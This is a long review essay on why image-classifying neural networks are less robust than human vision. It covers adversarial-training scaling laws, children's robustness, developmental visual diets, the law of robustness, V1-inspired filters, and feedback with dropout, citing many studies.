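Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far scale can take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images, which image generators had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. Such images add number, but little variety beyond what the generators can imitate. They then fitted the loss with a formula which, for images of ideal quality, is

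L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains.

More images helped. According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was about one percentage point more robust. The best new network trained on 500 million images. It classified 73.71% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks, a record at the time, and 93.68% without an attack.

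But the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate extrapolates very far, since their largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations.

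The ceiling may come partly from the test itself. Three researchers on the team also often misclassified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The researchers judged 727 of these images invalid, because the attack had left no clear object or had made the picture show something else. If people classified every attacked image that didn't fool the network correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

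People were still about 17 points ahead of the network on CIFAR-10 in 2024, a smaller gap than the network's raw score of 73.71% suggests. But the human result comes from only three researchers, and the attacks were designed to fool the network. People might do worse against changes designed to fool people.

Adversarial training also constrains a network only for image changes up to the size allowed in training. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual attack by looking for large, visible changes that left the network's answer correct. At one size of change on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still classified every image correctly, while a second network that the attack had not targeted classified only about 49% correctly. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training did not prevent this, because it never penalises a network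 for recognising a dog in what looks to people like coloured noise.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The benefit of variety fits a more general idea that Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024 and called contravariance. The harder a task is, the fewer networks can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. Adding another million photographs of the same kind barely changes the set of networks that can name photographs, whereas requiring them to name sketches as well can exclude much of that set.

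Cao and Yamins intended the principle to explain why networks trained on demanding tasks come to resemble the brain. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that their version didn't precisely define difficulty or the size of the solution set, and gives a mathematical version. Nayebi had already proved that if two minimal systems both perform almost perfectly on the same tasks, their internal representations can be converted into each other. The new paper proves that this conversion is linear for networks with certain common building blocks, so each unit in one network is a weighted sum of units in the other.

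Practical image classifiers are far from minimal. They have many more weights than their labels can determine, and even D'Amour and colleagues' copies of BiT differed on distorted images. A linear match between representations also doesn't guarantee equal robustness. Suppose one network represents shape and texture equally strongly, and another represents texture three times as strongly. A linear map converts one representation into the other. But if both networks then learn only their final weights, starting from zero, on images where the cues agree, the second will rely far more on texture, as the two-cue classifier did.

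The few solutions that remain may not be human-like. Standard networks already share many mistakes that people don't make, and in Feather and colleagues' experiments, larger training sets did not make late-layer metamers recognisable to people. Naming hundreds of millions of web pictures may still be too easy to rule out every solution that isn't human-like, and we can't use the informal principle to calculate how hard the task would have to be.

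## Does human visual experience supply constraints that image datasets lack?

A newborn's vision is blurry and nearly colourless, and takes years to reach adult sharpness. Meanwhile the child sees the same few rooms, faces and toys repeatedly, in continuous motion and from changing angles, rather than a shuffled collection of web pictures. Some of these conditions might rule out fragile solutions that labelled photographs allow. But people might be robust only because they have seen more images than the networks have, in which case a larger dataset could make networks equally robust.

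### Young children are already robust

If robustness came from accumulated experience, young children should be far less robust than adults. Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They kept the sixteen categories from Geirhos's earlier experiments but turned the task into a game. Each child saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then pointed to one of sixteen icons.

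Some participants saw images with salt-and-pepper noise, and others saw "eidolons", images in which a program has scrambled the local detail. Vision scientists designed eidolons for experiments, so the web images used to train networks probably contain much more noise than anything like eidolon distortion. The table shows accuracy on undistorted grey images and on the most heavily distorted ones.

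| Observer | Undistorted | Heaviest noise | Heaviest eidolon distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 74% | 31% | 29% |
| Ages 7–9 | 91% | 45% | 43% |
| Ages 13–15 | 95% | 51% | 53% |
| Adults | 97% | 53% | 55% |
| ResNeXt (1.3 million images) | 99% | 8% | 26% |
| BiT-M (14 million images) | 99% | 59% | 18% |
| SWAG (3.6 billion images) | 100% | 76% | 23% |

Under heavy noise, the youngest children were about four times as accurate as ResNeXt, a network trained only on ImageNet, even though they were much worse on undistorted images. They did worse on undistorted images partly because they hadn't learned all sixteen categories. They recognised airplanes nearly as well as adults did, but only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults.

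To allow for this, Huber and colleagues also divided each group's accuracy on distorted images by its accuracy on undistorted ones. Under the heaviest noise, the youngest children kept 43% of their accuracy, adults 55% and ResNeXt 8%. They describe the children's robustness as essentially adult-like. That is a little generous, since under the heaviest eidolon distortion the youngest children kept only 38%, while adults again kept 55%. Robustness seems to improve somewhat after the age of five, but most of it is already present by then.

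The children also did the task in much the same way as adults. On cue-conflict images, shape bias was 88% in the youngest group and 97% in adults, while no network exceeded 57%. On noisy images, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks.

The eidolon column suggests that training on more images is not enough to match human robustness. SWAG was trained on 3.6 billion images and easily beat adults on noise, but on the heaviest eidolons it did no better than children aged four to six. Small differences between networks mean little because each was tested on only 80 images per condition, whereas adults were about 30 points ahead of all of them.

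### Counting the images in a childhood

Huber and colleagues compared amounts of experience by counting fixations, the short pauses between eye movements during which people take in most visual information. They estimated that a five-year-old has been awake for 99 million seconds and makes 2.56 fixations a second, or about 254 million fixations in total.

That probably overstates the number of different images, because a room hardly changes from one fixation to the next. They therefore made three lower estimates by counting one fixation in three (a new image about every second), one in 24 (about every eight seconds) or one in 60. They describe the last as one image a minute, but a five-year-old makes 60 fixations in about 23 seconds. One image a minute would give 1.7 million images by that age instead of their 4.2 million.

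Networks present a similar problem because training shows them the same images many times. Huber and colleagues suggest comparing the number of different images in a dataset with the lower human estimates, and the total number shown, including repeats, with the higher ones. The accuracies below are averages over the two heavier levels of both distortions.

| Observer | Accuracy on distorted images | Different images | Total including repeats |
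|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 43% | 11 million | 254 million |
| Ages 7–9 | 56% | 17 million | 405 million |
| Ages 13–15 | 64% | 32 million | 779 million |
| ResNeXt | 28% | 1.3 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 51% | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWAG | 66% | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

(For people, the third column assumes a new image every eight seconds, and the fourth counts every fixation.)

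SWAG was about as robust as a fourteen-year-old but needed at least nine times as many images. Huber and colleagues conclude that children reach robustness with much less data than networks do. The evidence for this is weaker with BiT-M, a version of BiT that trained on 14 million images instead of 300 million. By these counts, it saw about as many images as a child of seven or eight and was nearly as robust on average. But the average makes it look more robust than it was, because it did better than adults on heavy noise and worse than the youngest children on heavy eidolons, while the children did about equally well on both.

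All of this is rough, as Huber and colleagues say. A fixation isn't equivalent to a photograph, and people choose where to look, which may make each fixation more informative. But nobody tells a child the object's name at every fixation, whereas these networks had labels of some kind for their images.

A more direct approach is to train networks on the kind of video a person sees and estimate how much they would need. According to Huber and colleagues, Orhan estimated in 2021 that networks learning without labels would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match human object recognition. A five-year-old has been awake for a little over three years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the available video, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the networks would still need thousands of years.

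Huber and colleagues also cite more encouraging results from networks trained on infants' head-camera recordings. These networks formed useful high-level representations, and some predicted activity in the brain's visual areas well. Infant video evidently contains a lot that a network can learn from, but it is difficult to reach human-level recognition using only as much video as a person would see.

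The recordings also show that toddlers see a small number of objects very often. Web collections seem to make networks robust mainly through variety, and toddlers see less variety. Children may compensate with kinds of experience that counting images doesn't capture. Huber and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks that learned from touch as well as vision became less sensitive to viewpoint. They also suggest that dreaming and imagination recombine memories into new training images, and cite a network that had sleep-like phases and became more robust.

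### Does evolution count as training?

A five-year-old's brain is the product of millions of years of evolution, so one could argue that it should be compared with a network already trained on a huge dataset rather than one that starts from random weights. On this view, children need few images because they inherit, in a sense, the benefit of what their ancestors saw.

Huber and colleagues accept much of this and don't find the children's efficiency surprising. Animals have to find food and notice predators in rain, fog and darkness, but no individual can see enough in childhood to become robust the way the largest networks do. Natural selection should therefore have favoured brains that learn from little data.

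A baby inherits a brain with a particular structure and particular ways of learning, which is an inductive bias. This inheritance is a good reason not to conclude that human learning is intrinsically better. It gives less support to the idea that more images are enough, because evolution doesn't pass on images. Engineers might reproduce the bias through very long pre-training or build it in directly, and the data from children don't show which would be easier.

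The data also can't separate what children inherit from what they learn early, because the youngest participants already had four years of visual experience.

### Starting out with poor vision

If quantity isn't the explanation, the order of children's visual experience might be. Several researchers have suggested that poor early vision is useful because babies who can't see fine detail have to learn from the overall form of things. Part of the evidence comes from children born with cataracts. After surgery, some have lasting trouble noticing changes in how facial features are arranged. But these children missed early vision in general, so their difficulties don't show whether blur itself is useful.

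Networks allow a cleaner test. Earlier experiments trained them on blurred images first, usually at one or a few fixed levels of blur. This made the networks more robust, but their shape bias remained far below that of humans. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fuller schedule, called a developmental visual diet, which gradually changes the training images to imitate human vision from birth to age 25. The schedule is based on decades of measurements of sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity.

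To imitate limited sharpness, the schedule blurs each image. The width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x),

where w is the width of the image and x is visual acuity, with normal adult vision at 20/20, or 1. For an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity gives 0.3, which is barely visible. For colour, the schedule mixes a grey version of the image with the original and increases the share of the original as the simulated child grows up.

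Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see faint differences in brightness. To imitate it, the schedule uses a Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns of different widths and strengths. It then removes every pattern whose power is below

T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the power of the strongest pattern, t is age in months, C is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are adjustable settings. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0, every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power disappears. When C reaches 1, T is zero and the whole image survives.

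Another setting determines how many months of life each epoch (one pass through the dataset) represents. At one month per epoch, the simulated age reaches 25 years at the end of the 300 epochs. At four months per epoch, it reaches 25 years after 75 epochs.

Lu and colleagues tried combinations of these settings on a small dataset and picked three. They then trained ResNet-50 with each on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and tested it on normal, sharp images. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a shape bias of 0.34. The mildest schedule, DVD-P, raised accuracy to 65.0% and shape bias to 0.70. The intermediate one, DVD-B, reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S reached 0.90, which is within the human range, but lost more accuracy than DVD-B.

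Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly for their shape bias, so a high shape bias on the small dataset was expected. But the same settings worked on ecoset and ImageNet without adjustment, and DVD-B also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers. Most of these figures each come from a single trained network, so small differences between them may be chance, but the jump from 0.34 to 0.70 or more is too large and consistent to be chance.

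### Contrast matters more than blur

Lu and colleagues trained one network for each combination of the three changes to find out which part of the schedule was responsible. Contrast clearly mattered most. Alone, it raised shape bias to 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three together in this experiment. Blur alone raised it only to 0.41, and blur with colour to 0.44, a difference that means little when it comes from single networks.

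Their explanation is that blur removes fine patterns, strong or weak, but leaves broad, faint ones that reveal little about shape. The contrast filter removes weak patterns of any width. An object's outline usually produces strong patterns and its surface texture weaker ones, so the filter mostly removes texture, which networks tend to rely on too much.

It's less clear how closely the filter reproduces what babies see. Lu and colleagues call it an approximation, and it sets its threshold relative to the strongest pattern in each image. They got similar results when they weakened faint patterns gradually instead of deleting them, and when they let sensitivity vary with pattern width as it does in infants, so the filter's exact form doesn't seem to matter much. It would be useful for training networks even if infants learned shape in some other way.

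### Does the order matter?

A network might benefit from images without texture at any point in training, in which case the schedule would be just another way of altering training images. The two-cue classifier with strong texture shows how order could matter. Its score is a·s + 3b·t, and both weights start at zero.

Suppose a network first trains on images without texture until shape alone scores 4, so a = 4 and b = 0. It then trains on images with texture until ordinary images score 6. Since b changes three times as fast as a, the weights end at a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. A cat with elephant skin now scores 4.2 − 1.8 = 2.4, so the network classifies it as a cat.

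If the order is reversed, training on ordinary images until they score 6 gives a = 0.6 and b = 1.8. Training on images without texture until the shape alone scores 4 then raises a to 4 but leaves b unchanged. The cat with elephant skin scores 4 − 5.4 = −1.4, so the network classifies it as an elephant. When shape comes first, the shape cue already predicts the labels well by the time texture is added, so further training teaches the network little about texture. When ordinary images come first, the network has already learned texture before it trains on shape alone.

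Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by also training networks with the simulated ages shuffled, which kept the same levels of blur, contrast and colour but presented them in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, networks trained in chronological order had a clearly higher shape bias, averaged over three networks for each schedule. Their preference for shape appeared by about 20 months and remained fairly stable as the images became sharper. This is good evidence that order affects shape bias. It doesn't establish that order affects accuracy on distorted images, because the results for adversarially trained networks showed that this accuracy need not follow shape bias.

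### Hidden shapes, distortions and attacks

The developmental schedule also helped on a harder test of overall shape. IllusionBench contains 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a medieval village, whose parts form the outline of something else, such as a cat or a guitar. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the hidden shapes, while DVD-S identified 36.2%. ResNet-50 trained on restyled images identified only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias on cue-conflict images. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model that Google has since replaced, identified 21.2%. DVD-S still missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes, which people find easy to see.

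Lu and colleagues then measured accuracy under sixteen distortions, using three networks trained with DVD-B and three trained normally. At high severities, the DVD-B networks were about twice as accurate as the others under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The gains under blur are partly expected from the 2018 experiments, since the DVD-B networks trained on blurred images. But they didn't train on noise or snow, so their training transferred better than training on a single distortion did in 2018.

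The only direct comparison with people was for blur, where DVD-B's accuracy roughly followed that of 20 participants on objects and faces. That comparison used a single trained network. For the other distortions, DVD-B may still be much less accurate than people, even at twice the accuracy of a fragile network.

The adversarial results are much less impressive than they first appear. Under the strongest version of a standard multi-step attack, DVD-B was right on 39% of images and the ordinary network on 11%. But the attack could change each colour value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly allow changes of up to 8 levels, which is over thirty times as much. The attack still reduced DVD-B's accuracy by a good part, even though its changes were too small to see.

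Lu and colleagues also describe several kinds of random noise as "black-box attacks". DVD-B did better on these than adversarially trained networks did and took less than a quarter of the time to train. But resistance to random noise counts as distortion robustness. Adversarial training remained effective against attacks computed for the network under test.

### Learning from a baby's video

Infants also learn from moving scenes, mostly without labels. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, combined these features with a simpler developmental schedule. Their images went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurry to sharp, in five stages each, with no contrast filter. They also trained the network to give similar representations to neighbouring frames of a video.

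The networks were first trained on videos that circle around single objects from ten categories, and a simple readout was then trained to name the objects. Performance on distorted images was measured with a normalised error score, where lower is better. With a ResNet, the colour schedule alone scored 84.8, blur alone 86.9 and neighbouring frames alone 86.2, while all three together scored 72.0. The combination was also the most accurate on undistorted images, at 72.9%.

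The order of the stages made some difference here too. Shuffling the colour stages raised the error from 84.8 to 87.3, and reversing them raised it to 94.1. A network trained only on full-colour images had an error of 90.8. Much of the benefit therefore came from including faded images at all.

Cai and colleagues then trained networks on recordings from a head camera worn by one child. They took a two-second clip from every two minutes of video, about 35,000 frames in total, which implies some 117 hours of recordings, or about ten days of a baby's waking life. The first 30% of training followed the developmental schedule. The rest was ordinary training with altered images, but it still required neighbouring frames to have similar representations. The table shows the results for the ResNet trained with SimCLR.

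| Test | Ordinary training | Shuffled schedule | Developmental schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the child's own video | 54.9% | 56.3% | 63.0% |
| Error score on distorted frames | 85.7 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet photographs (15 classes) | 75.2% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| Error score on distorted ImageNet photographs | 71.3 | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| Shape bias | 41.1% | 34.2% | 45.1% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 54.4% | 51.1% | 41.1% |

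The schedule made this network more robust to distortion, including on photographs unlike its training video, and barely reduced its ordinary accuracy. Two of the other three networks also did better on distorted ImageNet photographs with the schedule than with ordinary training, and the third did about the same. Each average covers three training runs. The advantage over the shuffled schedule looks large, but it may not come entirely from order because, as Cai and colleagues describe it, the shuffled version uses only ordinary training in the second phase, while the developmental version keeps the objective for neighbouring frames.

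They also report human-like shape biases, but their results don't support this. The highest shape bias was 45%, half that of a four-year-old, and the tests of shape used only three categories. On silhouettes, only one of the four networks did better than a network trained in the ordinary way, and the network with the highest shape bias did worse. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that blur and colour do little for shape bias unless contrast develops as well.

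### What motion and new viewpoints add

Motion can reveal an object that no single image shows. For example, a cat-shaped patch of dots might move one position to the right on a screen of random black and white dots while the rest stay still. Each frame alone is noise, so no image classifier could do better than guess. But between the two frames, about half the dots inside the patch change colour and none outside it do, so comparing the frames reveals the cat. Camouflaged animals become visible in a similar way when they move.

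In *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks*, Dunnhofer, Uwisengeyimana and Kar asked how motion helps people perceive objects whose boundaries are hidden by camouflage, clutter or other objects, and whether artificial networks use motion as biological vision does. As their title indicates, they found that current video networks are limited in this ability.

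*Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing networks with the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage in the brain's processing of objects. Neurons there respond to an object's movement as well as its identity, and the comparison used their responses to 300-millisecond natural videos. The paper argues that video networks will need new training objectives and architectural constraints to match these responses, so training on video isn't enough by itself. But a network could become more like a macaque's brain without becoming more robust, and vice versa.

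Motion also can't directly explain how people recognise the distorted photographs in robustness tests, because the photographs are still and shown for only a fraction of a second. If motion matters there, it must be because years of watching things move have changed how people see still images. Neighbouring video frames nearly always show the same object, so a learner can use them to group images without labels. Cai and colleagues trained networks with an objective that relies on this, which made the networks more robust to distortion.

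However, it needn't teach them shape. When a cat turns around, its outline changes completely but its fur looks much the same. A network that has to give both views similar representations can do so by relying on the fur. This could be one reason video increased shape bias so little in their experiments.

Learning how the views relate in space, such as predicting how a cat will look from another side, requires some information about the cat's three-dimensional form, which fur alone doesn't provide. Bonnen and colleagues matched human perception of three-dimensional shape with networks that had learned from several views and the camera's movement between them. A walking child has roughly the same information, because the brain receives signals about how the body and eyes are moving. Separate photographs don't include this information, however many there are. But a network that can perceive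 an object's form in a clear image isn't necessarily robust to noise or attacks.

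## Which architectural constraints make networks more robust?

If children inherit a brain that favours robust solutions, engineers could try to build some of its structure into a network. Ordinary convolutional networks already cope with any distortion they train on, so this structure wouldn't give them an ability they lack. A new architecture helps as a constraint only if it removes fragile solutions or makes training less likely to settle on them.

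Which solutions a design removes matters more than how many, because it can also remove human-like ones. BagNet can't use the arrangement of an object's parts, so it has fewer solutions available than ResNet-50, but the ones it loses include the most human-like.

### Fewer weights or more?

The simplest way to restrict a network is to give it fewer weights. AlexNet had five weights for every bit of information in its labels, which may have left it free to learn fragile rules, but a smaller network would not necessarily have been more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain conditions, a network needs far more weights to fit its training data smoothly than to fit them at all.

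In a smooth fit, small changes to an image can't change the output much. Bubeck and Sellke measured smoothness with the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope a function has anywhere. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a picture of a cat and −1 for an elephant. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker has to change the cat picture by at least one unit to bring the output down to zero. If the constant is 10, a change of a tenth of a unit may be enough.

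Their theorem concerns a network f with p weights and n training images, each consisting of d numbers. The labels must contain some noise, such as labelling mistakes, that nobody could predict from the images. Call its average variance σ². If the network's mean squared error on the training images is σ² − ε or less, it has fitted part of the noise, and with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ c · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

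where c stands for a constant and some logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that the output changes smoothly with the weights and that no weight is enormous. Finally, the images must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that any smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every point, as on a sphere with very many dimensions.

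The proof counts how many functions with Lipschitz constant L a network must be able to compute before one is likely to fit random labels of 1 and −1. Each such function is nearly constant, so it can't easily equal 1 on about half the images and −1 on the rest. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). If the network can compute N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times as large, so a fit is unlikely unless ln N is at least about nd/L². For a network with p weights, ln N is roughly p, so p must be at least about nd/L², which gives L ≥ √(nd/p), approximately. Keeping L close to 1 therefore takes about nd weights, compared with about n for fitting the labels alone.

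For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke used n = 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each. They guessed that the effective d is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000, because photographs don't vary in that many independent ways. If d is 2,000, nd is 28 billion, which falls within their estimate of 10 to 100 billion weights for a robust network. At the time, networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion weights. The lower bound on the slope is ten times as high with 280 million weights as with 28 billion.

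Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, similar reasoning gave them an estimate of 1 to 10 million weights. In earlier experiments with adversarial training on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 weights and reached 95% at 3 million. Their estimate matches these results only roughly, but much better than the old rule of thumb of one weight per training image.

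A large network can still be fragile under this law, because the theorem only gives a minimum for the slope. The steepest point could also lie far from any real photograph. Bubeck and Sellke note that a network could avoid the bound if engineers stopped its training before it fitted the noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) adds that for image distributions without isoperimetry, a number of weights proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension of the law from squared error to the losses commonly used for classification.

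These limits give no reason to expect smaller networks to be more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues did beat the previous record-holder with a smaller network, but they also trained it on more images. Size therefore seems to be the wrong thing to restrict. A useful constraint would limit which cues a network can use but leave it plenty of weights for the remaining cues. In the two-cue classifier, for instance, blocking texture would work just as well if the network had a billion weights for shape.

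### Filters from the visual cortex

Training normally sets the filters in a convolutional network's first layer. If a faint pattern of pixels predicts the label, training can create a filter that amplifies the pattern. VOneNet, which Joel Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a first stage that imitates the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The weights in this stage are fixed, so training cannot create such a filter there. An ordinary trainable network then processes the stage's output.

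*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the three parts of the V1 stage:

1. A bank of Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and direction in a small part of the image. The program draws the widths, directions and filter sizes at random from distributions that neuroscientists have measured.
2. 256 channels that imitate "simple" cells and 256 that imitate "complex" ones. A simple cell responds only if the light and dark stripes fall in the right places, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. The standard model of a complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the image's stripes shift by an angle φ, the filters respond with cos φ and sin φ, and √(cos²φ + sin²φ) is always 1.
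3. Random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons.

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers also made a case for fixed filters in *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (2020). They showed that convolutional networks can learn to classify images by a single pixel when it predicts the label, and that fixed filters modelled on V1 made networks less dependent on such cues. Broad filters would help because they dilute the effect of any one pixel. For example, a filter that averages a square of 9 by 9 pixels gives each pixel only 1/81 of the weight.

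But VOneNet's filters do more than blur the image, because they let most of the fine detail through. The 2024 paper adapted them to images 64 pixels wide, treating each image as 2 degrees of a viewer's visual field, or 32 pixels per degree. The finest filters responded to 11.3 stripes per degree, or one every 2.8 pixels, while the finest stripes an image can contain repeat every two pixels.

The filters may work by changing how strong each cue is when it reaches the trainable layers. When texture was three times as strong as shape in the two-cue classifier, it contributed nine times as much to the score. If fixed filters halved the strength of texture, it would be 1.5 times as strong as shape and contribute 1.5², or 2.25, times as much. Later layers could still learn to amplify texture, so the filters would make the texture rule less likely without excluding it.

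If this explanation is right, the mix of filters should matter, and apparently it does. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), which used a version of ImageNet-C with smaller images, found that striped filters improve robustness only if they represent images much as V1 does.

The benefits differ between distortions and attacks. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes VOneNet's improvement against adversarial attacks as "remarkable". It also reports that removing the filters for the finest stripes made the network more robust to blur but less robust to attacks. Attacks may become easier because a network with fewer kinds of filter has fewer cues, so an attacker needs to alter fewer of them. A later design combined several V1 stages, each suited to a particular attack or corruption, which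 suggests that no single set of filters was best against all of them.

### Noise inside the network

VOneNet's third part, the noise, can make a network rely less on fragile cues even without the filters. Suppose a unit's average response is 100 and the variance of the noise is also 100, so the response typically varies by 10 from one run to the next. A faint pattern that raises the average to 101 is hard to detect amid this variation, while an outline that raises it to 150 stands out. A network can still detect the faint pattern by pooling many units, but the noise makes the pattern less useful during training.

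*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) describes random responses as a surprisingly effective way to make networks less vulnerable to attacks. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

Such results need careful checking, because randomness can defeat an attack without making the network robust. The usual attack calculates how each pixel affects the loss, and in a noisy network the result changes from run to run. Suppose each pixel's true effect is 0.1, but noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. From a single run, the attacker picks the harmful direction for only 54% of pixels. The other 46% cancel most of the damage, leaving about 8% of the attack's full effect. If the attacker averages 400 runs, the error's standard deviation falls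 to 0.05, the direction is right for 98% of pixels, and the attack has 95% of its full effect.

A harmful change existed, but the first attack failed to find it. Researchers can avoid this mistake by averaging many runs at every step of an attack, or by turning off the network's noise. The 2024 paper on pre-cortical vision used VOneNets without noise, so unreliable gradients can't explain the robustness of its V1 filters. The paper also reported that modelling the processing before signals reach the cortex made networks more robust.

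### Feedback that needs noise

VOneNet imitates only the first stage of visual processing in the cortex and leaves out the brain's feedback connections. Several networks with feedback have done better than feedforward ones on degraded images. *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (2024) reported better results on corrupted digits and ImageNet-C, and reaction times and error patterns closer to people's. *Deep Feedback Models* found the biggest advantage when images were very noisy or training data were scarce.

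It's often hard to know whether feedback caused such improvements. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* that earlier studies often added other connections along with feedback, or gave one network more weights than another. Most also trained only one copy of each design, even though copies can differ substantially.

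Their own experiment controlled for these problems. They used small networks with three convolutional layers, which processed each image in ten steps and gave an answer at every step. All the networks had lateral connections, which carry a layer's activity over to the next step. Half also had feedback connections from the last layer to the first. The networks with feedback had 1,590,602 weights and the others had 1,570,522, so size can't explain a difference between the two groups.

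Greco and colleagues trained half of each group with dropout, a common technique that silences units at random during training. Each unit had a 50% chance of being silent at any step, as a simple stand-in for the variability of real neurons. They trained ten copies of each of the four combinations of feedback and dropout, all on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test images was about 70% for every combination, and slightly lower with feedback than without it.

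The researchers then tested the networks on noisy images and on adversarial ones. The table shows how feedback affected accuracy on the most heavily altered images.

| Training | Heavy noise | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | Feedback lowered accuracy | Feedback raised accuracy |
| With dropout | Feedback raised accuracy | Feedback raised accuracy |

The networks with both feedback and dropout did best on both tests. The study was published in *Patterns* in October 2026. In idw's press release about it, *Brain research* (2026), Greco says the team had expected feedback alone to be enough. *Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) reports that the researchers later extended the experiments to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

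Dropout probably helps by discouraging a network from depending on any single cue. In the two-cue classifier, suppose that shape contributes u to the score, texture contributes v, and the target score is 1. Dropout silences each cue half the time and doubles it the other half, to keep the average the same. The average squared error is then

(1 − u − v)² + u² + v².

The lowest value is 1/3, reached when u and v are both 1/3. A classifier that uses only texture can't get below 1/2. Dropout therefore favours using both cues equally, however strong the texture is in the image. A cat with elephant skin gets a score of zero, so the classifier makes no decision. This is still better than the result with weight decay, where every copy classified it as an elephant.

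Adding feedback connections doesn't by itself rule out any solution, because training can weaken them until they have no effect. Dropout may make them more useful, because if half of the first layer's units are silent, signals from the last layer can help fill in what is missing. In line with this, the first layer's activity after combining both streams generally resembled the feedback more closely in networks trained with dropout.

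Greco and colleagues also estimated how many independent factors are needed to describe the first layer's activity. In networks with both feedback and dropout, combining the two streams reduced this number on ordinary, noisy and adversarial images. They concluded that feedback keeps the network's activity within a compact set of patterns, while dropout stops units from depending too much on each other. The evidence is less clear on noisy images. Dropout made these networks more robust, but the combined activity had more independent factors with dropout than without it.

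Both tests were also limited. For the noise test, the researchers added new random noise at each of the ten steps. A network can average such noise over time, which would reduce it by about two-thirds if the steps were weighted equally. The noise in a photograph stays the same, so a person looking at it can't reduce the noise this way. The networks without feedback could also average over time, so the comparison was fair, but the improvement might not carry over to ordinary noisy photographs.

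The adversarial images came from a single-step attack on a separate two-layer network. Dropout was active only in training, so it couldn't have disrupted the attack as VOneNet's noise might. But an attack computed for one network misses weaknesses specific to the network being tested. The effect was also modest, with plotted accuracy under the strongest attack ranging only from about 34% to 40%.

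*On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021) directly attacked networks that have feedback. These networks used predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and the network adjusts its activity to reduce the error. The researchers treated the repeated steps as one long network so they could calculate each pixel's effect through every step. Networks with stronger feedback resisted these attacks better, and removing the feedback lowered accuracy under heavy noise. The journal version, *On the role of feedback in image recognition under noise* (2022), adds that the networks relied more on feedback as the noise increased.

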